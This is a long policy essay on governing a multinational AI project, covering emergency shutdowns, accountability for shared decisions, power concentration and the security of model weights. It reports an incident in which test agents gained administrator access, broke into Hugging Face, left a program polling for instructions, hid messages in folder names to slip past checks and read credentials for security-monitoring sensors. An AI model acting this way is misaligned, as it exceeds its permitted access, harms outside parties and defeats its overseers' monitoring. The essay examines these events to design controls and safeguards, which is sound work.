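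For most of the eight days, OpenAI did not know anything was wrong, so a 24-hour vote would have added fairly little to the total. Voting time will matter more as monitoring improves. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That warning would help staff who could act at once, but not a project whose members took two days to vote.

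### How quickly governments act

Governments have been much slower to prepare for the next incident. In late September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) listed the results of a summit between Trump and Xi, including a channel for the United States and China to contact each other about AI incidents. But according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the text didn't define an incident. In mid-November, VOA cited a Reuters report that the channel was not yet operating and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

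The next summit produced little more detail. On 20 November Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says nobody announced what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The US and China have practical questions to settle about their planned AI incident channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff the channel on each side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. He says they would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other, and would probably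 need to assign technical staff.

The threshold would make a big difference. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

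Seven weeks isn't unusually slow for diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on 20 June 1963 to set up their hotline and opened it on 30 August, ten weeks later. The time needed to create a channel is also weak evidence of how fast it will work once it exists. A joint project could settle many of these questions in its founding treaty, and its members would presumably trust each other more than Washington and Beijing do.

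A single government can be slow too. Six companies signed the White House accord on AI in September, but the administration did not meet them to set dates for some of the main controls until 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, about four months after they signed.

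Large groups of governments can also move quickly when they want the same thing. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, NATO's 19 members agreed to treat these as an attack on all members, provided the attacks had come from abroad. Agreement was presumably easier because the decision didn't commit any member to a particular response.

### Two keys in Bosnia

During the Bosnian war of the 1990s, the UN and NATO shared control over air power under an arrangement called the dual key. UN peacekeepers guarded several "safe areas", and NATO provided the aircraft. The aircraft could attack only if both organisations agreed.

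The arrangement caused trouble as early as March 1994, when French peacekeepers near Bihać came under fire and asked for air support. An American gunship was overhead, but the UN's civilian chief in the region, Yasushi Akashi, took hours to approve the attack, and the crew lost its chance.

The worst failure was at Srebrenica, a safe area guarded by a few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers. Bosnian Serb forces attacked it in July 1995. The UN's 1999 report on the fall of Srebrenica describes how requests for air support stalled within the UN. Officers in Sarajevo turned down an early request. On the evening of 10 July, the UN's military commander, General Bernard Janvier, considered another and decided to wait. The next morning there was confusion about whether the peacekeepers had submitted a proper request, and aircraft waiting in the air had to leave to refuel. Two planes dropped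 bombs that afternoon. Serb forces then threatened to kill Dutch peacekeepers they were holding, and the air attacks stopped. The town fell that day, and over the following days Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

Slow procedure was only part of the reason. The report says UN leaders were reluctant to use air power at all. They feared that the Serbs would think the UN had entered the war, that the UN could not stop NATO once it began, that aid deliveries would suffer, and that the Serbs would take revenge on peacekeepers. The last fear was reasonable, because Serb forces had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage after air strikes in May. With a faster procedure, UN leaders might simply have refused sooner.

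On 26 July the UN's secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, delegated the authority to give the UN's consent to Janvier, which removed Akashi from the decision. On 28 August a mortar attack on a market in Sarajevo killed dozens of people. Janvier was away, so General Rupert Smith held that authority. He decided that day to seek air strikes, without consulting the governments whose troops he commanded, and NATO began a large air campaign about a day and a half later. Smith used some of that time to let British peacekeepers leave Goražde, where Serb forces could have captured them.

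Delegation probably helped, but several other things had also changed. Western governments had agreed in July to respond more forcefully, and far fewer peacekeepers were within reach of Serb forces. Who held the key also mattered, because Janvier had hesitated at Srebrenica and might have hesitated again.

The case is decent evidence that requiring a second party's consent can delay urgent action, and that a partner with something to lose may refuse to act even as a disaster unfolds. Members of a joint project could be in a similar position. A government whose hospitals depended on the project's model would be reluctant to switch it off, just as the UN was reluctant to endanger its peacekeepers. Members could make that decision easier by keeping backup systems that worked without the model.

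The comparison with AI has limits. In Bosnia, NATO did not attack unless both key holders agreed. A dual key for releasing AI models would likewise prevent either partner from releasing a dangerous one alone. It would create the problem seen at Srebrenica only if stopping a system also required both keys. There is much less reason to make an AI shutdown difficult than an air strike, because air strikes can kill the wrong people, whereas developers can usually resume a paused training run from a saved copy. Nobody knows whether earlier air strikes would have saved Srebrenica.

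### A director who can stop the work

The simplest way to shut systems down faster is to let the project's director stop any system without asking the members. In the example of the escaped system, the chance of irreversible damage is 2% if the director acts within an hour, compared with 62% if the members take two days.

Most alarms will be false, though. Suppose one in twenty is real. An immediate stop then prevents irreversible damage in 3% of cases (0.05 × 60%) and is needless in 95%. Stopping immediately is worthwhile if the damage would be more than about 32 times as bad as a needless stop.

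Pausing a training run for a day would waste $4.8 million if it used 100,000 chips costing $2 an hour each, which is a small sum for a project of this size. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could do serious harm, so the director would also need less drastic options, such as cutting the model's internet access first.

Delegation also depends on the director's judgment. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff could have recommended stopping the test, but they advised against stopping it. In MacAskill's plan, an American majority could probably choose the director, and the other members might suspect that she would ignore dangers whenever the US government was in a hurry. Members who don't trust the director may insist that she phone them before acting, which would bring back much of the delay. They would have less to fear if she could stop work on her own but not start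 it.

They could also give several people the power to stop a system, as MacAskill does with kill switches. But more switches mean more false alarms, just as more reviewers do when one objection is enough. If each of nine governments had a 2% chance per year of using its switch wrongly, the project would have a 17% chance per year of at least one wrongful shutdown. A switch also can't undo everything a system has done. At Hugging Face, the agents had installed a program that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Shutting down OpenAI's models would have stopped the agents from sending new instructions but left the program in place.

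The director would need permission to warn outsiders as well. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the attack began. If a joint project's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, the Chinese government might think the attack was deliberate, and nine governments could lose hours agreeing on how to word a message.

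### Triggers agreed in advance

Members can also agree beforehand on events that will stop a system automatically or oblige the director to stop it. OpenAI similarly plans to define which kinds of behaviour require a response and who may pause or end the affected work. It is also developing software that will end a test if the staff it alerts don't respond within a short time.

With that software, a test would stop if nobody responded, instead of continuing. This would be especially useful in a joint project, because a committee will probably not respond on a Sunday. A rule that stopped any test in which agents gained administrator access, and kept it stopped until an investigation had finished, would have ended OpenAI's tests by 5 July at the latest. It might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

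However, triggers can be too narrow. At first, OpenAI's agents left each other messages in files. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, the agents put them in folder names instead. An alarm that checked only for suspicious files would have missed these messages.

Broad triggers have the opposite problem. If a project runs 1,000 tests a month and its triggers wrongly stop 1% of them, it will have ten false alarms a month. Staff may get into the habit of restarting stopped tests, and eventually they will restart a dangerous one.

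Agents may also be able to interfere with the alarm. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An automatic stop therefore needs to run on equipment that the agents can't reach, and to depend on events that people can observe, such as unauthorised internet access. A trigger based on whether a model has become "dangerously capable" could lead to a long argument. Anthropic's tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.

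Agreeing on triggers takes time, but the members can do it before a system is out of control. MacAskill's plan would require two-thirds of the votes to adopt a policy on when development may continue. The triggers could become outdated while the members negotiate changes. One solution would be to let the director tighten the triggers without a vote but require a vote to relax them.

Defenders may need permissions in advance too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. If a joint project had a monopoly on the most capable models, it would have to decide beforehand which defenders could use them without the usual filters.

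### Reviewing a stop afterwards

Members may be more willing to allow emergency stops if they can review them afterwards. They also need to decide what happens if they disagree, since a deadlock could let a dangerous system restart or keep a safe one off.

A compromise would be to keep the system off but gradually make it easier to restart. For example, a restart might require all nine founding members to agree in the first week, but only six after a month of tests that found nothing wrong. Only time spent testing should count toward the month, since otherwise members who wanted a restart could just wait. Tests might miss a subtle fault, so this rule would sometimes let members restart an unsafe system that a stricter rule would have kept off.

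The review could also make the next director too reluctant to stop work. If the members dismiss a director after one needless stop, her successor will probably wait until she is certain, and by then it may be too late. When only one alarm in twenty is real, a director who rightly stops work at every alarm will do so needlessly 19 times out of 20, and the members will have to accept that.

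## Who answers for a decision that many governments share

If nine governments jointly approve an AI system that later kills people, it may be much harder to say who should answer for the deaths than to identify a director who stopped work needlessly. Critics worry that governments will also decide less carefully if none of them expects to answer for the result.

Accountability for a decision has three parts: people can identify who made it, whoever made it has to explain it, and they suffer consequences, such as losing their job or paying compensation, if it causes harm. Some of these parts can be present without the others. A minister may explain a disaster at length and keep her job, and a company may pay a huge settlement without anybody finding out who made the mistake.

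Shared control can weaken accountability in three ways. If a council decides by consensus, without recording a vote, outsiders can't tell who pushed for the decision and who went along. Each national parliament can question only its own ministers, who may refuse to discuss what other members told them in confidence. People harmed by a decision usually can't sue an international organisation in a national court.

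### Nine governments and a contractor

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the two usual responses, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everybody, both distort responsibility. The person in charge may have been unable to prevent the harm, and blaming everybody treats careful and careless officials alike.

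Thompson argued that individuals are responsible more often than they admit, even when a shared decision makes it seem that nobody is. They are responsible if they helped cause the harm and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

Suppose the nine founders in MacAskill's plan all approve a model that helps run electricity grids, after its developer advises them that it is safe. A month later the model causes a blackout in a country outside the project, and hundreds of people die. Each founder can say that it relied on the developer's advice and that the other eight also approved the model, while the developer can say that it only gave advice.

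Most of the governments can truthfully say that the deployment would have gone ahead without their approval. Deployment needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. If only the founders hold votes so far, the United States has about 78% of them, so nothing can pass without it. But the project needed only five of the other eight founders, and all eight agreed, so any one of the eight could have refused without stopping the deployment.

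Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if this excuse works for one government, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore asks whether an action would have been necessary if no other action had been sufficient. If we set aside three of the eight approvals, the project would have needed each of the remaining five. Any of the eight governments could have been among those five, so they all share responsibility.

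The governments can also say that they relied on the company. The company can say that it only gave advice, and its engineers can say that they ran the tests in the contract. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it wasn't deliberate or negligent. Officials can still be to blame if they didn't foresee the exact fault but should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A company paid on approval has a reason to play down warnings, so a government that never asked for independent tests can't put all the blame on the company.

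A small member might say it had no choice, because the United States would have punished it for refusing. Thompson thinks officials who say this usually mean they disliked their options. The small member could perhaps have asked for a trial on one grid, and it is responsible for not asking.

Responsibility is also easier to assign when the failure is described narrowly. Investigators can probably identify who decided not to test the model on a failing grid, even if they can't say who caused the blackout.

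Even within one country, a warning can fail to reach the people making the decision. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. NASA staff challenged the advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The officials who approved the launch did not know about the original advice, and all seven crew members died. A joint project would put more people between the engineers and the ministers who vote.

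After a disaster, the members might prefer not to find out who was at fault. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes how the bipartisan commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson objects that reformers need to know who did what to know which jobs to redesign. By contrast, a more independent commission traced the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico to a series of identifiable mistakes. Investigators chosen by nine governments would have at least as much reason to avoid naming individuals as Republicans and Democrats did, so the founding treaty should assign investigations to outsiders.

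### Cholera in Haiti

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a court must dismiss a claim against one without deciding whether it did anything wrong. There is good reason for this, because without immunity the courts of one member could seize the organisation's money or dictate its policy. CERN, whose own scientists carried out most of the safety review of its collider, also has immunity. The draft treaty in MacAskill's note doesn't mention immunity or compensation for victims.

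The cholera epidemic in Haiti shows how immunity can affect the people harmed. It began in October 2010, soon after UN peacekeepers arrived from Nepal, where cholera was endemic. The victims alleged that the UN had not screened the peacekeepers, and that human waste from their base had contaminated a river system that tens of thousands of people relied on for water. Philip Alston, a UN special rapporteur, concluded in 2016 that the scientific evidence pointed overwhelmingly to the peacekeeping mission as the source. By then 9,145 people had died and almost 780,000 had caught the disease.

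A 1946 treaty gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives it, but also requires the UN to provide some other way to settle private claims. In 2013 the UN refused to consider claims from Haitian cholera victims, saying the claims would require a review of political and policy matters. Lawyers then sued in New York on behalf of 5,000 victims (Mcfadden, 2016, *US appeals court upholds UN immunity from Haiti cholera suit*). The UN did not appear in court, but the US government argued that the UN was immune.

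The victims replied that the UN could claim immunity only if it offered them another remedy. Three appeal judges on the Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016). They found that the treaty contains only one exception to immunity, an express waiver, and no words such as "provided that" or "on condition that" to make immunity depend on the duty to settle claims. The UN was therefore immune even if it had ignored that duty.

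Another group of victims pointed to reports from the 1990s in which the UN accepted "liability" for damage by peacekeepers. In *LaVenture v. United Nations* (2018), the Second Circuit held that the UN did not waive its immunity in these reports either, because they were about claims commissions outside the courts. The UN never set up such a commission in Haiti.

Alston had called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016), a lawyer's commentary, argues that the *Georges* ruling proved him wrong about the law, though it adds that the UN should offer some remedy. But the judges decided only that American courts could not hear the case. They did not decide whether the UN had broken its duty to settle the claims in some other way, which was a large part of Alston's complaint.

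In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to the Haitian people and proposed material assistance for those worst affected by cholera, according to UN News' *UN’s Ban apologizes to people of Haiti* (2016). His *Remarks to the General Assembly on a New Approach to Address Cholera* put the cost of the whole plan, which also covered work against the disease itself, at around $400 million over two years. By the end of 2025 the UN's cholera fund had received $21.9 million from donors, according to UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). That is about 5% of the target, though donors could also give through other channels. If the whole fund had gone to the families of the dead, they would have received about $2,400 for each death.

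The victims eventually got an apology, but they had no way to make anyone pay. UN member governments could choose whether to contribute, and most of the victims had no vote in any of the richer member countries.

### The Netherlands and Srebrenica

An organisation's immunity doesn't always protect its members. Hasan Nuhanović worked as an interpreter for the UN's Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica. After the town fell in July 1995, his father and younger brother took shelter at the Dutch base. The peacekeepers made his brother leave. They would have let his father stay, but he went with his son. Bosnian Serb forces murdered both men.

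The Dutch state argued that the UN was responsible because the peacekeepers were under its command. In September 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a state and an international organisation can both be responsible for the same act, and that the state is responsible if it had effective control over that act. The Dutch government had such control because it had joined the UN in deciding how to evacuate the base after the town fell. The court also rejected the state's argument that judges should be reluctant to review what troops do on such missions.

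This is a useful precedent for a joint project because it shows that a government can't escape responsibility merely by sharing a decision. But it took Nuhanović 18 years, and he won because he could show that one government had controlled the particular act. In 2019 the same court held the state responsible for sending roughly 350 other men away from the base, but not for what the peacekeepers did before the late evening of 11 July, while the UN was still in control. It also limited the damages to 10% of the victims' losses because it estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of surviving if they had stayed.

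A government could therefore reduce its legal risk by leaving more decisions to the organisation. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would be the easiest member to hold responsible, since it would have most of the votes and half the computing power. A small member that only approved a deployment might persuade a court that it had no control.

Dutch politicians also faced consequences that UN officials did not. The cabinet resigned in April 2002 after an official inquiry into the massacre, although an election was only a month away.

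### Making somebody answerable

Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands is to appoint particular people to watch for faults in the organisation and hold them responsible if they fail to act. A joint project could have one safety officer with sole authority to certify a system. The governments could refuse to deploy a certified system but could not deploy an uncertified one. Every deployment would then have one person's name and reasons attached to it.

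Thompson says overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, and admits that these requirements can conflict. An officer who learns about problems from friends on the staff may struggle to judge those friends. She also needs protection from the governments, which could deny her the staff to test a model and then blame her when the model failed. A single fixed term would help, as would the right to publish any request for resources that the governments refused. Since she would sometimes be wrong, the governments would still need several teams to give her evidence.

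Other employees may know about a danger before she does. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that American law could protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that disclosure would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Staff of an international organisation usually can't rely on national employment law, so a joint project would need to put similar protection in its treaty.

The governments could also publish their votes and reasons. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted. The European Central Bank doesn't, partly because its members might come under pressure to favour their own countries. In a joint project, a minister who knows her vote will become public has to be ready to defend it, but she may find it harder to vote against a company that employs thousands of people at home.

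Victims would still need a way to claim compensation, and *Georges* suggests how the treaty could provide one. It could grant immunity only if the project accepts an independent tribunal and pays what it awards. Some organisations already have weaker protection than the UN. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that organisations covered by a general American immunity law can be sued over commercial activities, as foreign governments can. Selling AI services might well count as a commercial activity, so the project could be sued over it unless its treaty gave it stronger protection.

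Victims could also sue the company that built the model. But in the United States, a military contractor can often avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. If courts applied that rule to the grid model, the company could cite the governments' approval as a defense, while the governments claimed immunity.

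The 1972 Space Liability Convention handles shared responsibility more simply. If a space object causes damage on the ground, the state that launched it must pay, whether or not it was careless. States that launch something together are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them, and that state can then try to recover the others' shares. If an international organisation accepts the convention and then fails to pay an agreed claim within six months, victims can claim the money from its members.

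An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a decision. Suppose a deployment is worth $0.4 billion to each of nine governments, or $3.6 billion in total, but has a 5% chance of doing $100 billion of damage in other countries. The expected damage is $5 billion, which is more than the total benefit. Suppose also that three of the nine governments would refuse to pay if the damage happened.

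| Rule | Victims recover | Expected cost to each government that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each member owes one-ninth | $67 billion | $0.56 billion |
| Joint and several liability | $100 billion | $0.83 billion |

With immunity, every government gains from the deployment. Under either of the other rules, the six that expect to pay lose more than they gain and should vote against it. Joint and several liability also gives them a reason to care about their partners' finances, so they might insist that every member pay into a fund before the project deploys anything.

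Such a rule can make governments pay without settling who was most to blame. Thompson (2004) notes in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation.

The convention has been less effective in practice than on paper. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million three years later. Only states can make claims under the convention, so a victim needs a government that is willing to act. Liability would also do little about the worst dangers, because a government can't compensate millions of dead people, and there might be no working courts after a loss of control.

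### Companies and secret national projects

Private companies are easier to sue than governments because they have no general immunity and courts can make them hand over internal documents. Their boards can also dismiss a chief executive. But a company can lose no more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the loss. A company may also control what outsiders learn about an accident, as OpenAI did when it limited the outside review of the Hugging Face attack to one week.

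If a secret national project causes harm, only one government is to blame, but victims may be unable to obtain the evidence, and the government may have immunity in its own courts. The United States tested nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada in the 1950s and early 1960s. People who lived downwind and developed cancer sued, and in 1984 a judge awarded some of them damages. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987 because the law protected the government from claims over policy judgments. In 1990 Congress agreed to pay $50,000 each to people who had lived in the affected areas and developed certain cancers.

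The victims in Nevada and Utah waited decades, but they were American voters with representatives in Congress. People harmed by a joint project outside its member countries would be in a position more like that of the people the UN harmed in Haiti. A joint project's advantage over a secret national one is that each government could demand explanations from the others if it wanted them.

### Several owners or several projects

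Besides causing harm by accident, the people in charge might use the AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials willing to obey them. *How to make the future better* warns that advanced AI could, in principle, be aligned to a single person, who would no longer need their cooperation.

MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is safer than one democracy for two reasons. Each government fears that another will dominate it, so each will demand checks on the project. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so it is very unlikely that most of a coalition's leaders do. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be about 0.09%.

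That figure exaggerates how much a coalition helps. Authoritarian politics can spread from one country to others, and even a 2% chance that most of the leaders turned authoritarian together would be more than 20 times as large. MacAskill's plan gives the United States a majority, so the risk in most decisions would also depend on one president. The other founders could refuse to approve a change in the model's basic aims or to unlock its encrypted weights. But half the computing power would be in the United States, and a president who sent troops into the data centres could ignore the votes. The founders' kill switches would then help only if the other leaders noticed in time and were willing to use them.

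Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in Forethought's 2024 note. They judged that a single Western project would probably be harmful because it would remove independent centres of power. With fewer outside experts, someone could more easily secretly train the AI to be loyal to themselves. Without competitors, the project could keep its best systems to itself and leave everyone else with weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, partly because a president can supervise one project more easily than several.

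The two views are compatible, because MacAskill compares a coalition with control by one government, while Hadshar and Davidson compare a single project with several. In his own note, MacAskill also favours regulated private development over a coalition on abuse of power.

Suppose the chance that somebody uses AI to seize power is 3% with several regulated companies, 5% with a coalition and 10% with one national project. Without a coalition, the risk is 10q + 3(1 − q) per cent, where q is the chance that one government takes over AI development. The coalition's 5% is lower than this only if q is more than 2/7, or about 29%.

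The authors seem to differ about this chance. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar expect that if a private company is about to build AGI first, its government will step in, probably in haste and without allies. Hadshar and Davidson had argued that a single project was not inevitable, because rising costs might leave room for two or three developers and governments could work with them through defence contracts. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the possibility of an AGI project becoming a world government counts in favour of a coalition, not that a coalition is best overall.

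MacAskill and Hadshar also prefer a coalition of democracies to a project in which the whole world votes. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, the figure was 31%, which is still worrying.

The members' checks on one another would mainly protect the members. Nine governments could prevent one another from taking over and still agree to exploit other countries. Under MacAskill's plan, cooperative non-member countries would be promised a share of the profits and a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, but if the project had the UN's immunity, those countries could not enforce either promise in a national court. The founding arrangements would be temporary, with the draft treaty calling for permanent ones within five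 years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the members might have controlled the most capable AI for years, and other countries would have little to bargain with.

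## Leaks when many governments hold the secrets

Countries outside a joint project could try to steal what they couldn't get by bargaining. Critics think shared ownership would make this easier, because a spy would need to infiltrate only one member government. Whether they are right depends on what the spy wants, because model weights, training methods and news of the project's progress leak in different ways, and some are much easier to protect than others.

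### What a thief could take

A thief who copies a model's weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) put the cost of doing this to one Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Their joint report also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks, where the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both models' developers publish the weights, so nobody had to steal them, but a stolen model would be just as easy to misuse.

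Stolen training methods are more useful to a rival developer than to an ordinary criminal, because using them takes enough chips and engineers to build models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that stolen weights provide one model, whereas a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of progress let a developer reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

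In July 2026 DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If his company were two years behind on methods and stole the ones it lacked, its 16,000 chips could do as much as 128,000 could without them.

Both kinds of theft shorten the lead. In the race model, a leak that raises the rival's capability from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the joint project's safety from 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Methods that make AI safer without making it more capable are an exception, and the project should probably share them freely with its rivals.

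A rival may also find out how far the project has got. This is hard to prevent, because even a lack of publications can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

A rival could become more reckless if it learns that the project is nearly finished, but it might relax if it learns that the project is further from finishing than it feared. The members may therefore want to release some information about their progress on purpose. They couldn't restrict this information to a handful of people anyway, because ministers need to know what they are voting on. If each of nine governments briefs 20 people, and each person has a 0.2% chance per year of passing on what they hear, the chance of a leak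 is 30% a year, compared with 4% if only one government does so.

### Nine copies or nine shares

Suppose each holder of a full copy of the weights has a 5% chance each year of having it stolen. If all nine founders in MacAskill's plan held a copy, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

This would soon use up the benefit of merging. Safety was 0.375 before the merger, which is halfway between 0.5 without a leak and 0.25 with one, so the merger improves safety on average only if the chance of a leak is below 50%. With nine full copies, the chance passes 50% in the second year. With one copy, that takes 14 years. (This is somewhat unfair to the merged project, because it assumes that separate developers never leak.)

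Under the plan in MacAskill's note for Forethought, each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed.

The project does this with secret sharing, a technique the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It encrypts the weights with a key, which is a very long number, and gives each founder a share of the key. This avoids two problems with cutting the file into nine pieces. Each piece would give a thief a ninth of the model, and if one piece went missing, the members would no longer have a complete model.

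Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. We can draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One person alone can't, because a line through (1, 10) could cross the axis at any height.

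To require six people, the project would replace the line with a curve:

y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

A computer picks the five numbers a₁ to a₅ at random. Six points are enough to work out the curve, but five points are consistent with every possible key, so a thief with five shares has learned nothing. (Real systems use a type of arithmetic based on remainders, so that a share doesn't even hint at the size of the key.)

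If each of the nine founders has an independent 5% chance of losing its share in a year, the chance that exactly six do is 84 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95³, where 84 is the number of ways to choose the six. Adding the chances for seven, eight and nine gives about one in a million. The members could also still open the file if fires destroyed three shares.

However, stolen shares add up over time. After ten years, each founder has a 40% chance of having lost its share at least once, and the chance that at least six founders have lost theirs is about 10%. The project can prevent this buildup by issuing new shares every year, from a new curve that crosses the axis at the same point. Shares from different years can't be combined, so a thief would have to steal six in the same year.

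### When the weights are in use

Secret sharing protects weights in storage, but a data centre has to unlock them to run the model or train it further. Cryptographic methods for computing with data that stays split up are currently far too slow for frontier AI. MacAskill's plan would divide the computing power among the founding countries, so several data centres might hold unlocked copies at once.

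The table assumes that each data centre running the model has a 5% chance per year of losing the weights. It also assumes a 1% chance that one flaw exposes every share, such as a bug in encryption software that all nine founders use.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% |
| A full copy in each of nine countries | 37% |
| Key split nine ways, independent losses, model not in use | 0.0001% |
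| Key split nine ways, possible shared flaw, model not in use | 1% |
| Same, with the model running in one data centre | 6% |
| Same, with the model running in three data centres | 15% |

The shared flaw makes theft from storage almost 9,000 times as likely as it would be if the founders lost their shares independently. Even so, once the model is in use, most of the risk comes from the data centres, so the number of places that run the model matters much more than the number of governments that own it.

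*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for protecting AI from the most capable governments. The rules would keep unencrypted weights in sealed-off parts of a network, each confined to one building, and physically limit how fast data can leave. The speed limit would be a strong defence for weights because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need about six months at one megabit a second.

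Under these rules, large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. This is a problem for a joint project, because spreading out the data centres makes it harder for one member to take over. Keeping the weights in one building protects them best from outsiders, but it also puts them all in one country.

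The country that hosts the data centre could also steal the weights. The draft rules call for chips that decrypt the weights only internally, but the weights are still unencrypted inside the chip during a calculation. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short of what they want, and that the chipmakers' security promises don't cover physical attacks. A host government could send in engineers and take as long as it liked, unless the other members noticed and shut the data centre down.

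### What people carry in their heads

Limiting data transfer speed does little to protect training methods, because some are simple enough to explain in a short conversation. At one megabit per second, a page of notes takes about a fortieth of a second to send.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, mostly in security, about how such methods might leak. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties. An earlier RAND study, summarised in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to steal weights. The new study adds six ways to steal methods, such as looking over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of people in conversation.

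The risk depends heavily on how many people know a whole method. If each has a 0.1% chance per year of passing it on, the chance of a leak in any year is about 10% with 100 people and 39% with 500. A joint project that hired one company's researchers wouldn't necessarily add many people who know the method. Ministers need to know what a model can do, but seldom how its developers trained it. However, governments that pay for a project will probably want their own scientists to learn from it, and a reviewer who suspects that a model is cheating on its tests may need to see the training methods.

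Secrets can also leak from a single company. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. He took more than 2,000 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). The files described the chips, networks and software Google uses to train its models. Ding told potential investors in China that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that while he was in China, he had an intern use his badge to make it look like he was at the office.

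A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He then sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The short sentence suggests that a joint project couldn't rely on criminal law to deter its staff from stealing secrets, particularly if they could move to a country that wouldn't extradite them.

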